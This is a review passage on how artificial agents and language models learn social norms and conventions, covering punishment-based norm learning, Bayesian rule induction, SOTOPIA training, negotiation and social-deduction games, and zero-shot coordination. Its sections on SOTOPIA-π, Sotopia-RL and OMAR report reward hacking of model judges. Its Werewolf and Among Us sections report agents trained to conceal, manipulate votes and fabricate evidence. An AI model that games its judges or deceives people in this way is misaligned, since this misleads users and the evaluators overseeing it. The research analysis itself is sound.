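In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents decide which behaviour to punish. When one agent is close enough to zap another, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all such decisions in the group, along with what the deciding agent could see.

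Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a second neural network that estimates whether the group would punish the behaviour in a given scene. Agents refrain from zapping far more often than they zap, so the training gives the two kinds of decision equal total weight. An output above 0.5 then means that the scene is more typical of zaps than of decisions not to zap. For example, if grey agents are the targets in 60 per cent of zaps but appear in only 30 per cent of decisions not to zap, the classifier's output for a grey agent should approach 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67.

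The designers also added a motive to punish in line with the group. An agent that zaps somebody receives an extra reward of

+α if the classifier's output is at least 0.5, and −β if it is below 0.5.

Agents get no extra reward for not zapping. In the main experiments, the penalty β for a zap that went against the group was twice the reward α for one that conformed. In the example, every agent now has a reason to zap grey neighbours, so they do it more often. The new records make the pattern clearer, and a slight early tendency grows into a rule. Similar feedback turns a small lead for a letter into a convention, but here the agents converge on whom to punish.

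Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the first, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster when it fills a larger share of the patches, so everyone benefits if the whole group plants one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. In the second game, apples grow only if the group cleans up one of two types of pollution much more than the other, so enough agents have to clean up the same type.

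In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and agents that have been eating turn grey, so free-riders are easy to spot. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes it for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Agents have a selfish reason to zap even before any norm exists, because a frozen rival can't take the nearest berry. These early zaps give the classifier its first examples.

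Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups of agents with a motive to punish in line with the group brought the dominant colour to more than half of all berries on average. They also earned a higher total reward than groups that used the same learning algorithm but lacked this motive. Over ten runs of the pollution game, the groups with the motive concentrated better on one type of pollution and again earned more. These totals include the penalties that agents suffered but exclude the artificial reward for conforming.

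The improvement came from a change in whom the agents zapped. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game. Vinitsky and colleagues measured how much more likely an agent was to be zapped when free-riding, and when planting the second most common colour, than when planting the dominant colour. This is the difference p − q from the start of the section, the signal an agent needs to learn that conforming is safer.

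### How these norms went wrong

Some groups settled on blue. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those who didn't, training the classifier reinforced that pattern. Uniform blue fields can still be better than a patchwork in which agents undo each other's planting, but uniform red or green would have doubled the reward per berry for half the agents and left the other half no worse off. The mechanism rewards agreement and doesn't compare possible norms. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games it might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms.

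The norms were also fragile in a way that human norms usually aren't. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let its training continue in the pollution game, the group's reward rose sharply at first and then quickly declined. They could not establish why, but they suggest that once all the agents stop free-riding, the records contain no new examples of free-riders being punished, so the classifier may lose the ability to distinguish free-riders from cooperators, and free-riding can return. Another possibility is that agents kept hitting cooperators by accident while exploring, and the classifier learned this as the norm.

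Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did worse than those with the full public record, but better than those without the motive. The classifier judged each situation from a single image, so it could learn only norms about something visible, such as colour, and could not have detected a broken promise.

Unlike the agents in the poison experiment, these agents chose the content of their norm. They did not solve the enforcement problem, because their designers had given them a preference for punishing what others punish. Research on people has proposed something similar, and Köster and colleagues cite the idea that a slight tendency to conform could supply the missing reward. But this experiment starts with the tendency built in and examines its consequences.

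### Inferring a rule from restraint

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents learn rules without punishment. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of rules and infers those rules from what they do. The framework, called a norm-augmented Markov game, adds these beliefs about the group's rules to a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting step by step in a shared world.

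The evidence for a rule is behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. For example, an agent might come across ripe apples in somebody else's territory. If no rule forbids taking them, taking them might be worth 0.85 more to the agent than walking on. Oldenburg and Tan assume that agents usually but not always choose the more valuable action, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each action's value. The chance that the agent takes the apples is then e^0.85 / (e^0.85 + 1), or about 0.7, and the chance that it walks on is 0.3. If a rule forbids taking the apples, and breaking it reduces the value of taking them by 3, taking them is worth 2.15 less than walking on. The chance of taking them then falls to about 0.1, and the chance of walking on rises to 0.9.

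Now suppose that a newcomer gives the rule a probability of 5 per cent. It sees one agent walk past the apples, and Bayes' rule gives

P(rule | walks past) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

Walking past is three times as likely with the rule as without it, so each case triples the odds that the rule exists. The probability is 59 per cent after three cases, 93 after five and 97 after six. Oldenburg and Tan's learner counts a norm as acquired at 95 per cent, so it would need six cases here. If it then saw one agent take the apples, which is seven times as likely without the rule, the probability would fall to about 85 per cent. Two more cases of walking past would bring it back above the threshold. These numbers are illustrative, but the experiments used the same kind of update for 68 candidate rules.

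The Bayesian learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules about apples, territory, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. It learned most of these rules within 300 steps, whereas the agents in the poison experiment trained for hundreds of millions of steps. The comparison favours the Bayesian learner because it started with a list of possible rules, a good model of its world and a full view of what every agent did, while the agents in the poison experiment had to learn basics such as what a berry was.

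With all five norms in force, the learner had found 83 per cent of them by the end, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real. In some runs it accepted a rule that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, a condition that never arose because the cleaners kept the river cleaner than that. It also accepted overlapping rules, such as one that applies above 30 per cent dirt and another above 40, because it updated each rule as if no other existed. Its average confidence in one real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaner, reached only 0.4. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and when they failed, the learner counted this as evidence against the duty.

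Such errors matter when norms pass from one generation to the next. Oldenburg and Tan replaced agents at the end of their lives with newcomers that knew none of the rules. The ban on picking too many apples survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps. Duties tied to a particular role died out even when lives lasted 600 steps, since a newcomer might have only one older agent in that role to learn from. When three agents started with no norms and tried out possible ones, they converged on shared rules, but many of these had no function.

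### A wish to comply

An agent that has identified a rule still needs a reason to follow it. In Oldenburg and Tan's model, an agent that breaks a norm loses reward equal to a penalty multiplied by its belief that the norm exists. The arithmetic is the same as for punishment, except that the agent's belief replaces the risk of getting caught. If breaking a rule gains the agent 1 and the penalty is 4, obedience is worthwhile when the agent is more than 25 per cent sure of the rule. In the experiments, the agents used simpler procedures, either obeying every rule above the 95 per cent threshold or drawing a sample of rules to obey for a while.

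Oldenburg and Tan defend this choice by arguing that designers can often make machines want to comply. That is reasonable for an agent whose builder controls its motives. It does not help with an agent that somebody else built to maximise its own profit, and Oldenburg and Tan agree that sanctions are important there. They also point out that a sanction is both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to obey it. In the poison experiment the agents learned from both at once, whereas the Bayesian framework would let an experimenter vary them separately.

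Each of the three designs builds in a motive that the agents might have been expected to develop themselves. Köster and colleagues reward punishment, Vinitsky and colleagues reward punishing with the majority, and Oldenburg and Tan make disobedience unpleasant. The three studies all date from before 2025 and use at most sixteen agents in simple grid worlds. They are good evidence that agents can learn to carry out a norm once they have a reason to, and two of them are also good evidence that a group can settle on what the norm requires. They are much weaker evidence that enforcement would arise among agents that pursue only their own reward.

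### Norms and punishment among language models

Language models know a lot about rules before they meet another agent, so a newcomer mainly has to find out which rules apply locally. Sarkar and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as a newcomer to an imaginary farming village called Skymeadow. One or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick, and the villagers criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. The villagers follow fixed scripts, and the newcomer's only instruction is to "be a good citizen". It doesn't know whether the villagers take notice of the chieftains.

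The newcomer has what Sarkar and colleagues call a normative module. Before acting, it predicts whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to the chieftains whose views match the community's. For example, if it halved a chieftain's weight after every mismatch, three mismatches would reduce that weight to an eighth of its original value.

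In one experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain and criticised those who obeyed. The newcomer with the module still tended to pick the chieftain's apples when one villager was present. With five villagers, it almost stopped, while a GPT-4 agent without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism. In the other experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

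The model's weights never changed, so the newcomer's learning counts as run-time interaction. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean the code around a language model that builds its prompts and tracks its state. The harness stores what the newcomer learned about the chieftains, and without that record the same model would return to Skymeadow without that knowledge.

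The study reveals little about why agents enforce norms. The villagers criticise because they are scripted to. The harvest has no modelled payoff, so the newcomer gives up nothing by conforming. The agents' statements about their norms can also be misleading. In a sample transcript, four agents remind each other that the elders taught them to value a varied harvest, but then all pick bananas.

Like the poison experiment, Bin Tareaf's 2026 version of the ultimatum game rewarded punishment, because the responder gained by rejecting a low offer. Yet only one of the twelve models rejected low offers consistently. Training on the game's rewards would have pushed the others towards doing the same.

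The responder in this game is also the victim, so its choices don't show whether a model would accept a loss to punish a wrong done to somebody else. The naming game doesn't show this either. Its agents occasionally accepted losses to lower a partner's score, but the partner had broken no rule. A better test would let a bystander punish at a loss to itself, and vary both the size of that loss and whether the other agents disapprove of the offence. Running the test before and after multi-agent training would show whether the training changed the bystander's choices.

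## What do language models learn by talking and competing with one another?

The agents in the poison experiment had to learn what a berry was before they could learn not to eat it, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. Training it further with other models therefore raises the question of whether it learns anything new about norms or only gets better at using what it learned from that text. Much of the research uses SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023.

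### How SOTOPIA scores a conversation

Each situation has two characters, each with a profile and a private goal. In one, Sam wants to persuade Mia to come on a trip she has already turned down. A language model plays each character and can speak, gesture, perform a physical action or leave. There are 90 situations, including a hard subset of 14.

Afterwards a judge scores each character on seven criteria. The judge is usually a model judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's output, although some studies also use people. The criteria have three different scales:

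- goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10;
- relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5;
- keeping one's secret and following social rules run from −10 to 0.

The overall score is the average of the scores on the seven criteria. Because the scale for social rules stops at 0, a considerate character scores no higher on it than one that merely breaks no rule. Averaging also lets the criteria offset each other, so an agent that loses 2 points for breaking a rule but gains 3 for reaching its goal raises its overall score. An agent trained on the average would have a reason to break rules whenever the gain was large enough, as the berry-eaters did when punishment was too rare.

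### Imitation and practice

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small model, in two stages. In the first, GPT-4 played both characters in newly invented situations and scored how well each reached its goal. Mistral then learned to imitate the high-scoring conversations, a method called behaviour cloning. In the second, Mistral played both characters and learned from its own best conversations, which GPT-4 again selected.

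Imitation accounted for most of the improvement. Across all 90 situations, GPT-4 gave the original Mistral an average of 5.07 for goal completion. Practice alone raised this to 5.83, imitation alone to 7.27, and imitation followed by practice to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's own score.

People rated the trained model less favourably than GPT-4 did. On the hard situations, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 and itself 5.89, a gap of only 0.18 points. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25, a gap of 0.96. Wang and colleagues found that the difference between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew as training raised the score GPT-4 gave, which is what one would expect from mild reward hacking.

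Human raters scored the trained model 1.11 points higher than the original on social rules, although the training had selected conversations only for goal completion. This is good evidence that the model's conduct improved, but it doesn't show that practice caused the improvement, because the model had also imitated GPT-4.

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which lines helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judge how much every line had contributed. The reward for line t was

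r_t = G × a_t,

where G is the score for the whole conversation and a_t is the line's contribution, between 0 and 1. If a conversation scores 9, a line with a contribution of 1 earns 9 and a line with a contribution of one third earns 3. They calculated similar rewards for relationship and knowledge, and averaged the three. Social rules were not part of this reward. A second network learned to predict the reward from the conversation up to that point, and GRPO then trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on those predictions, one line at a time.

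How the reward was divided among the lines of a conversation mattered a great deal. On the hard situations, a model that had only imitated GPT-4o scored 6.76 for goal completion. Reinforcement learning that gave every line the full score lowered this to 5.61. Crediting lines individually raised it to 7.21, and adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised it to 7.81. When GPT-4o judged each line without seeing how the conversation turned out, the score was 6.69, no better than imitation. Rewarding relationship alone produced a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding the goal alone. Being pleasant may help a speaker achieve its goal, or GPT-4o may score everything higher in a friendly conversation.

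Yu and colleagues argue that their model was not reward hacking, because its advantage held with five different partners and five different model judges, and human ratings rose too. But people scored the full new method only 0.48 points higher than the SOTOPIA-π method on goal completion, about half of GPT-4o's 0.97-point increase. The last step, from rewarding the goal alone to rewarding all three criteria, raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and the human score by 0.09.

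### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole conversations in which a single network plays every participant, a method they call OMAR. At each turn, the network writes one line for each participant simultaneously, using prompts that describe their different roles. It adds these lines to a shared transcript, which all the participants see before the next turn. On SOTOPIA, the conversation continues until somebody reaches their goal or leaves, with a limit of five turns each. GPT-5 then scores both participants on all seven criteria, including social rules, and each participant's combined score becomes its reward.

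GRPO doesn't suit this arrangement because it compares independent responses to the same prompt, whereas a buyer and a seller have different prompts and affect each other's results. OMAR instead uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward to expect from any point in the conversation. PPO credits a participant's words when the reward turns out to be higher than the critic's estimate.

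The algorithm first assigns credit to turns. In simplified form, with the decay factor of 0.9 that Jiang and colleagues used, the credit for turn t is

A_t = δ_t + 0.9 A_{t+1},

where δ_t is the change in expected reward over that turn. Suppose a participant speaks three times. The critic expects a final reward of 4 at the start, 6 after the first turn and 5 after the second, and the actual reward is 8. The changes are +2, −1 and +3. Working backwards, the third turn gets a credit of 3, the second gets −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and the first gets 2 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 3.53.

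Next, the algorithm treats each turn's credit as a reward given at the end of the turn and divides it among the turn's tokens (the words and parts of words the model writes). Ordinary PPO would treat the entire conversation as one long string of tokens, which would make the credit for any one token vary too much for stable training.

Jiang and colleagues evaluated the trained Qwen2.5-7B by having it hold 100 conversations with the untrained version. It did better with this partner than either another copy of the untrained model or the SOTOPIA-RL model did. The gains were moderate on SOTOPIA's own criteria and larger on five criteria that the reward had not included: compromise seeking, persuasion, strategic commitment, empathy and the pursuit of mutual benefit. Compromise seeking improved most. In one conversation, the seller wanted $2.00 a pound for apples and the buyer wanted to pay $1.50.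 The trained model offered $1.80 for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery.

The second test was Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know each other, and the villagers have to identify them through discussion. After each round, the players vote to eliminate somebody. The werewolves win if they equal or outnumber the villagers. The reward didn't require a judge, because everyone on the winning side received 1 and everyone on the losing side 0, with a quarter taken off for players eliminated early. With a trained Qwen3-4B, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. If Jiang and colleagues played 100 games per condition, as they did on SOTOPIA, the 17-point difference would be about two and a half times its standard error, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

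### How much came from self-play?

The rise in the win rate is the best evidence in the study, because the rules of the game determined who won. It doesn't show which social skills improved. Jiang and colleagues report how often players engaged in particular behaviours, but their table compares players who survived with players who were eliminated:

| Behaviour in Werewolf | Survivors | Eliminated players |
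|---|---|---|
| Werewolves concealing their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolves manipulating the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves supporting each other | 41% | 32% |
| Villagers protecting valuable allies | 32% | 14% |
| Villagers recognising deception | 51% | 34% |

These differences could appear without any learning. Concealment may help werewolves survive, but werewolves that survive for other reasons also have more rounds in which to conceal themselves. Showing that training taught concealment would require counting how often werewolves conceal themselves before and after training, over the same number of rounds.

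The SOTOPIA result has a different weakness. GPT-5 supplied the reward and a version of GPT-5 did the evaluation, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5 scores highly. The five additional criteria don't solve this problem, since the same judge scored them. The improvement in compromise is also unsurprising, because a judge that gives partial credit for a partly achieved goal, and further points for a good relationship, rewards compromise even if the word appears nowhere in the reward.

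Models may also learn to make strategic commitments without learning to keep them. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so an empty promise receives the same reward as a sincere one. People have norms about keeping promises because they meet again, but this training does not penalise broken promises.

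Jiang and colleagues conclude that rich social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision". Nobody scored the conversations by hand, but training began with supervised learning on good conversations, which for Werewolf included games played by human experts. The evaluation compares the final model with the untrained one, not with the model after this supervised stage. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement in the SOTOPIA-π experiment, so the supervised stage could account for much of the improvement here too.

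GPT-5 also checked every line during training. A line had to sound natural, show some reasoning, follow the format and avoid faults such as repeating the instructions or mixing languages. Lines that failed received no reward for their turn, and Jiang and colleagues stopped training when too many failed. They report that without these precautions, training easily collapsed into severe reward hacking and produced little of value.

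The reason is that the credit calculation can reward a bad turn if the conversation ends well. In the example above, the second turn made the participant's prospects worse but still received a credit of 1.7. The problem is worse in Werewolf because one side always wins. Even if every player talks nonsense, the winners may have produced half of it, and training reinforces that half. Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers were less exposed to this problem because a draw counted as a loss for both sides.

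### Cooperation and competition in the same game

SOTOPIA and Werewolf differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what competition itself contributes. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) varies the objective within one game, Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. They exchange messages and then privately submit the items they want. If the two requests add up exactly to the items available, each player scores the value of its items. Otherwise, both score zero.

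If the items are worth X to one player and Y to the other, the first player's reward is

R = X + λY.

When λ = 0, each player is scored only on the value of its own items. Liao and colleagues call this setting semi-competitive because both players still need a deal. When λ = 1, each player's score is the combined value of both players' items. When λ = −1, it is the player's own value minus the other's. If a deal is worth 6 to one player and 7 to the other, they score 6 and 7 when λ = 0, 13 each when λ = 1, and −1 and +1 when λ = −1.

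GPT-3.5 played 500 games with a copy of itself, learned to imitate the conversations that had scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Under the semi-competitive objective, its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 with a copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. Under the cooperative objective, where scores are higher because they include both players' items, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. These games are a much stronger test than a conversation with the untrained model, because the human partners had played no part in the training and the scores came from the game itself.

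Training models to compete strictly in a negotiation game went badly. Both players score 0 if they fail to agree, so a player who expects to come out behind does better by refusing a deal. Few games produced a positive score to learn from, so Liao and colleagues had to add agreements that scored zero to the training data. The models then began submitting the items that the other player should get. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to split three books, with two for Ann and one for Ben. If both submit the other's share, their requests still add up to three and the game accepts the deal. If only Ann does so, both request one book and the deal fails. The habit worked between copies of the same model, but in preliminary trials with people, about 95 per cent of games ended without agreement.

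This result doesn't prove that competition prevents social learning. GPT-3.5 initially reached valid agreements with itself in only 6.8 per cent of games, so under strict competition it had few good examples to imitate. OMAR's Werewolf players also trained on a game with winners and losers, but they had first learned from human experts. Models seem to learn social skills from competition only if they can already play at a basic level. If they can't, their few successes may come from habits that no one outside the training shares.

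The successful models also didn't learn much about bargaining. Their scores rose almost entirely because they completed more deals. The semi-competitive model's agreement rate with people rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent, but scores in the games that ended in a deal didn't improve over the rounds of training (a correlation of −0.04). In fewer than half of all its games with people, the trained model reached a deal that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

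The models learned to follow the rules of the game and stay consistent. The share of messages that misstated an item's value, proposed something impossible or contradicted an agreement fell from 27 to 6 per cent in semi-competitive games and from 24 to 4 per cent in cooperative ones. An earlier study of the same game had found that self-play increased deception. The new figures don't clearly show that the models became more honest, though, because the measure counts confused statements as well as lies.

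In this game, imitating people worked nearly as well as self-play. When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people, it scored 4.8 with human partners, against 4.9 for the model that had gone through self-play. Adding two rounds of self-play after imitation raised the score to 5.7. Self-play is therefore useful where no human examples exist, and can add to imitation where they do.

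### Games that reward deception

Lying is optional in a negotiation, but some players in social deduction games can't win without it. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a text version of the video game *Among Us*. (Bidipta Sarkar, who led this study, is not the Sarkar of the Skymeadow experiment.) Four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, each player speaks twice and then they all vote on whom to eject. Unlike in most games of Werewolf, players may have seen evidence, such as somebody leaving the room where the body lay.

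A win or loss at the end says little about the quality of a particular remark, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. For listening, a crewmate learns to predict the imposter's identity after each message. For speaking, it earns the resulting change in the crewmates' beliefs:

reward = B_after − B_before,

where B is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The imposter's training reverses the sign, so it earns reward by making the others less certain of the truth.

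The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from training them to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Crewmates began to accuse suspects by name and cite evidence, some of which they invented. The speaking reward depends only on whether a statement moves the others towards the right suspect, so a convincing fabrication about a guilty player is rewarded as much as an honest report. Sarkar and colleagues regard this as potentially dangerous outside the game.

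Imposters learned to copy the way crewmates talked and to shift blame onto others. Untrained imposters also shifted blame, though less often, so training strengthened a tactic the model already used. Crewmates still won between 51 and 56 per cent of games against imposters trained specifically to beat them.

It is hard to find one social skill that every environment rewards. SOTOPIA rewards agreement that looks good to a judge. Cooperative Deal or No Deal rewards openness, and the trained models often told their partners exactly what each item was worth to them. The semi-competitive version rewards a quick, valid deal, and its conversations got shorter. *Among Us* rewards persuasion on both sides, while Werewolf rewards concealment on one side and suspicion on the other. A model trained to win at Werewolf learns to lie, and lying to people who expect the truth breaks a norm in most of life.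 Lying is acceptable within the game because the players have agreed to it, but the reward does not take that agreement into account.

Comparisons of already trained models give mixed evidence on whether such skills carry over between games. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026) ranks seven models on 21 games scored by their rules rather than by a judge. Qwen3-32B came first at Chicken, a game of nerve without conversation, and last at Werewolf. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) found that eight models performed more consistently across five games that mix cooperation with competition. Success correlated more with influence over others, adaptability and, surprisingly, being easy to predict than with skill at predicting others. These are correlations, and a model judge rated influence and adaptability, but they suggest that deception is less useful when players also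 need each other's cooperation.

In games with fixed rules, the rules decide who wins, so models don't learn to please a judge. Researchers have built large collections of these games for both training and testing. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* describes one such collection, TextArena, whose co-founder Leon Guertler says there that nobody knows what superhuman negotiation would look like. A game's score can show that one player negotiated a better deal, but not whether the other player would want to negotiate with that player again.

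### New norms, or better use of old ones?

All of these models started with some knowledge. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the training situations, based on keywords from collections of social norms, including Normbank. GPT-4 also provided the example conversations, so much of what Mistral learned had come from human text through another model.

Another experiment shows how much a model can improve through run-time interaction, without any change to its weights. In SPARTAN, the second half of *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, GPT-5-mini plays 30 games against itself, reads the records and writes a playbook, which is then added to its prompt. Werewolves with the first playbook won 50 per cent of games, compared with 23 per cent without one. Playbooks from one game sometimes helped in another, by up to 27 points. A similar improvement after weight training therefore need not mean that the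 model acquired new social knowledge.

The evidence is weak, though. Each figure comes from 30 games and has a margin of error of about 18 points. Villagers given a playbook did worse, falling from 77 to 50 per cent, and the study did not compare playbooks with irrelevant text of the same length. Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing in most of the games that depend on discussion. It often repeated the previous speaker, and continued to do so after recording the fault in its own playbook. Writing down a rule was not enough to make this model follow it, but training its weights might help.

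To test whether training teaches a model to recognize social rules or to apply them, an experimenter could show it conversations before and after training and ask which lines break a rule. If the model identifies those lines equally well both times but breaks fewer rules itself after training, it has learned to apply rules it could already recognize.

An experiment could show that interaction taught a model a new rule only if the model couldn't have read about that rule. An experimenter could invent two communities that play the same discussion game. In one, players object when somebody makes an accusation before being asked. In the other, they object when a witness waits to be asked. The experimenter would train one copy of the same model in each community, clear both copies' contexts, and ask each whether a bystander would object to a given remark. Pre-training couldn't explain opposite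 answers, because both copies had read the same text. A third copy should train on transcripts from one community without taking part. If it learned the rule equally well, that would show that observing the community is enough to learn its rule.

The *Among Us* experiment produced something close to such a rule by accident. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, some groups stopped speaking in discussions. Only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted to eject the speaker. Silence had become a convention, with ejection as the punishment for breaking it. Enforcing it required no sacrifice, since ejecting the imposter won the game. The crewmates are unlikely to have got this rule from human players, for whom discussion is the point of the game.

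The silent crews won nearly every game at first, but their strategy would have failed against an imposter that also kept quiet, or with a crewmate that didn't follow the convention. Sarkar and colleagues therefore stopped one crewmate from learning, so the others had to work with a partner that kept talking. This prevented the group from settling on silence, but it also removed the clearest case in these experiments of language models developing a social rule of their own.

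## Do conventions learned among agents fit the ones people follow?

The silent *Among Us* crews beat the imposters they had trained with, but a single talkative crewmate could have ruined their strategy. A person who meets a trained agent is like that crewmate, because the person took no part in the training that formed the agent's habits. Researchers therefore compare an agent's score in self-play with its score in cross-play, where it has not trained with any of its partners.

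A mismatch between agents' conventions and people's matters less in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges in such a game, and the game is balanced, the resulting strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A Go program, for example, doesn't need to share its opponent's habits. Self-play offers no such guarantee in a cooperative game, because the best move depends on what the partner will do.

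### Ten levers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play the agent always matches its copy, so it learns to choose one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0. Each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so two independently trained agents match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never leads them to it, because an agent that is certain to match its partner scores higher with any of the other nine.

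The method that Hu and colleagues call other-play changes the partner. The agent still trains with its own policy π, but the partner's version has its labels shuffled. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where J is the expected score and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. If the agent pulls the third lever, its relabelled partner pulls each of the nine with equal probability, so the agent expects 1/9. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, because its payoff is different, so pulling it earns 0.9. Training would favour the tenth lever even if it paid only 0.12.

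This works with any partner that also ignores labels, but people use labels. Hu and colleagues mention the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. They can succeed because some places stand out to both. If the levers had numbers, many people might pull number one. If 60 per cent did, an agent that also pulled it would earn 0.6 on average, while an agent that pulled the tenth lever would earn only 0.36 even if everyone else pulled that one.

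### Private signals in a card game

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five coloured stacks by playing cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Players who have agreed on a code can use a hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

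Twelve agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent, for example, hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took this as a request to play the second. The colours are interchangeable, like the nine equal levers, so a code that uses blue would work as well with red. Other-play, which shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, raised the agents' average score with each other to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether each card was safe to play or discard raised that score from 2.52 to 17.65 without other-play, and from 15.32 to 22.07 with it.

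Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play bot was not one of the worst cases. It had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training, but that score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

Shuffling the colours also leaves other arbitrary choices open. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are shuffled. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the problem is general. Several incompatible strategies can score equally well under other-play, which then has no consistent way to choose between them. They added a rule for breaking such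 ties, but noted that this line of research had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Watching the group first

An agent can avoid guessing a group's conventions if it sees how the group behaves. An early demonstration, *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), trained ten agents to drive around a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did badly when it was moved to a group that drove on the other side.

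Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave a newcomer a few observations of the group it was about to join. The newcomer still trained in simulation, but its training now maximised

reward + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over observed situations s and the actions a that members of the group took in them. The second term grows as the newcomer becomes more likely to do what they did. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to put it on the correct side of the road. Imitating those 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

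Practice in the simulator teaches the agent how to reach a destination without crashing, a skill that is the same on either side of the road. It can't reveal which side a particular group uses, because both sides work equally well. Multi-agent training can therefore produce a convention, but matching a particular community's convention requires information about that community. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer needed the same kind of information when it inferred a group's rules from what the members refrained from doing.

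A richer set of conventions requires more information. In a second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, and agents that had trained separately did badly when paired. Again, combining a fairly small number of observations with self-play led to high scores.

Observations can also lead agents to a better convention than they would find alone. In a third game, two players could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, since hunting earns nothing unless the partner hunts too. Agents that observed hunters often did learn to. In all three games, however, the established group consisted of trained agents that followed one stable convention, and human groups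 are less uniform.

### Staying close to human play

By 2022, researchers were using large records of human games in a similar way. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players move simultaneously and can order their units to support another player's attack or defence. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to signal willingness to cooperate through their moves.

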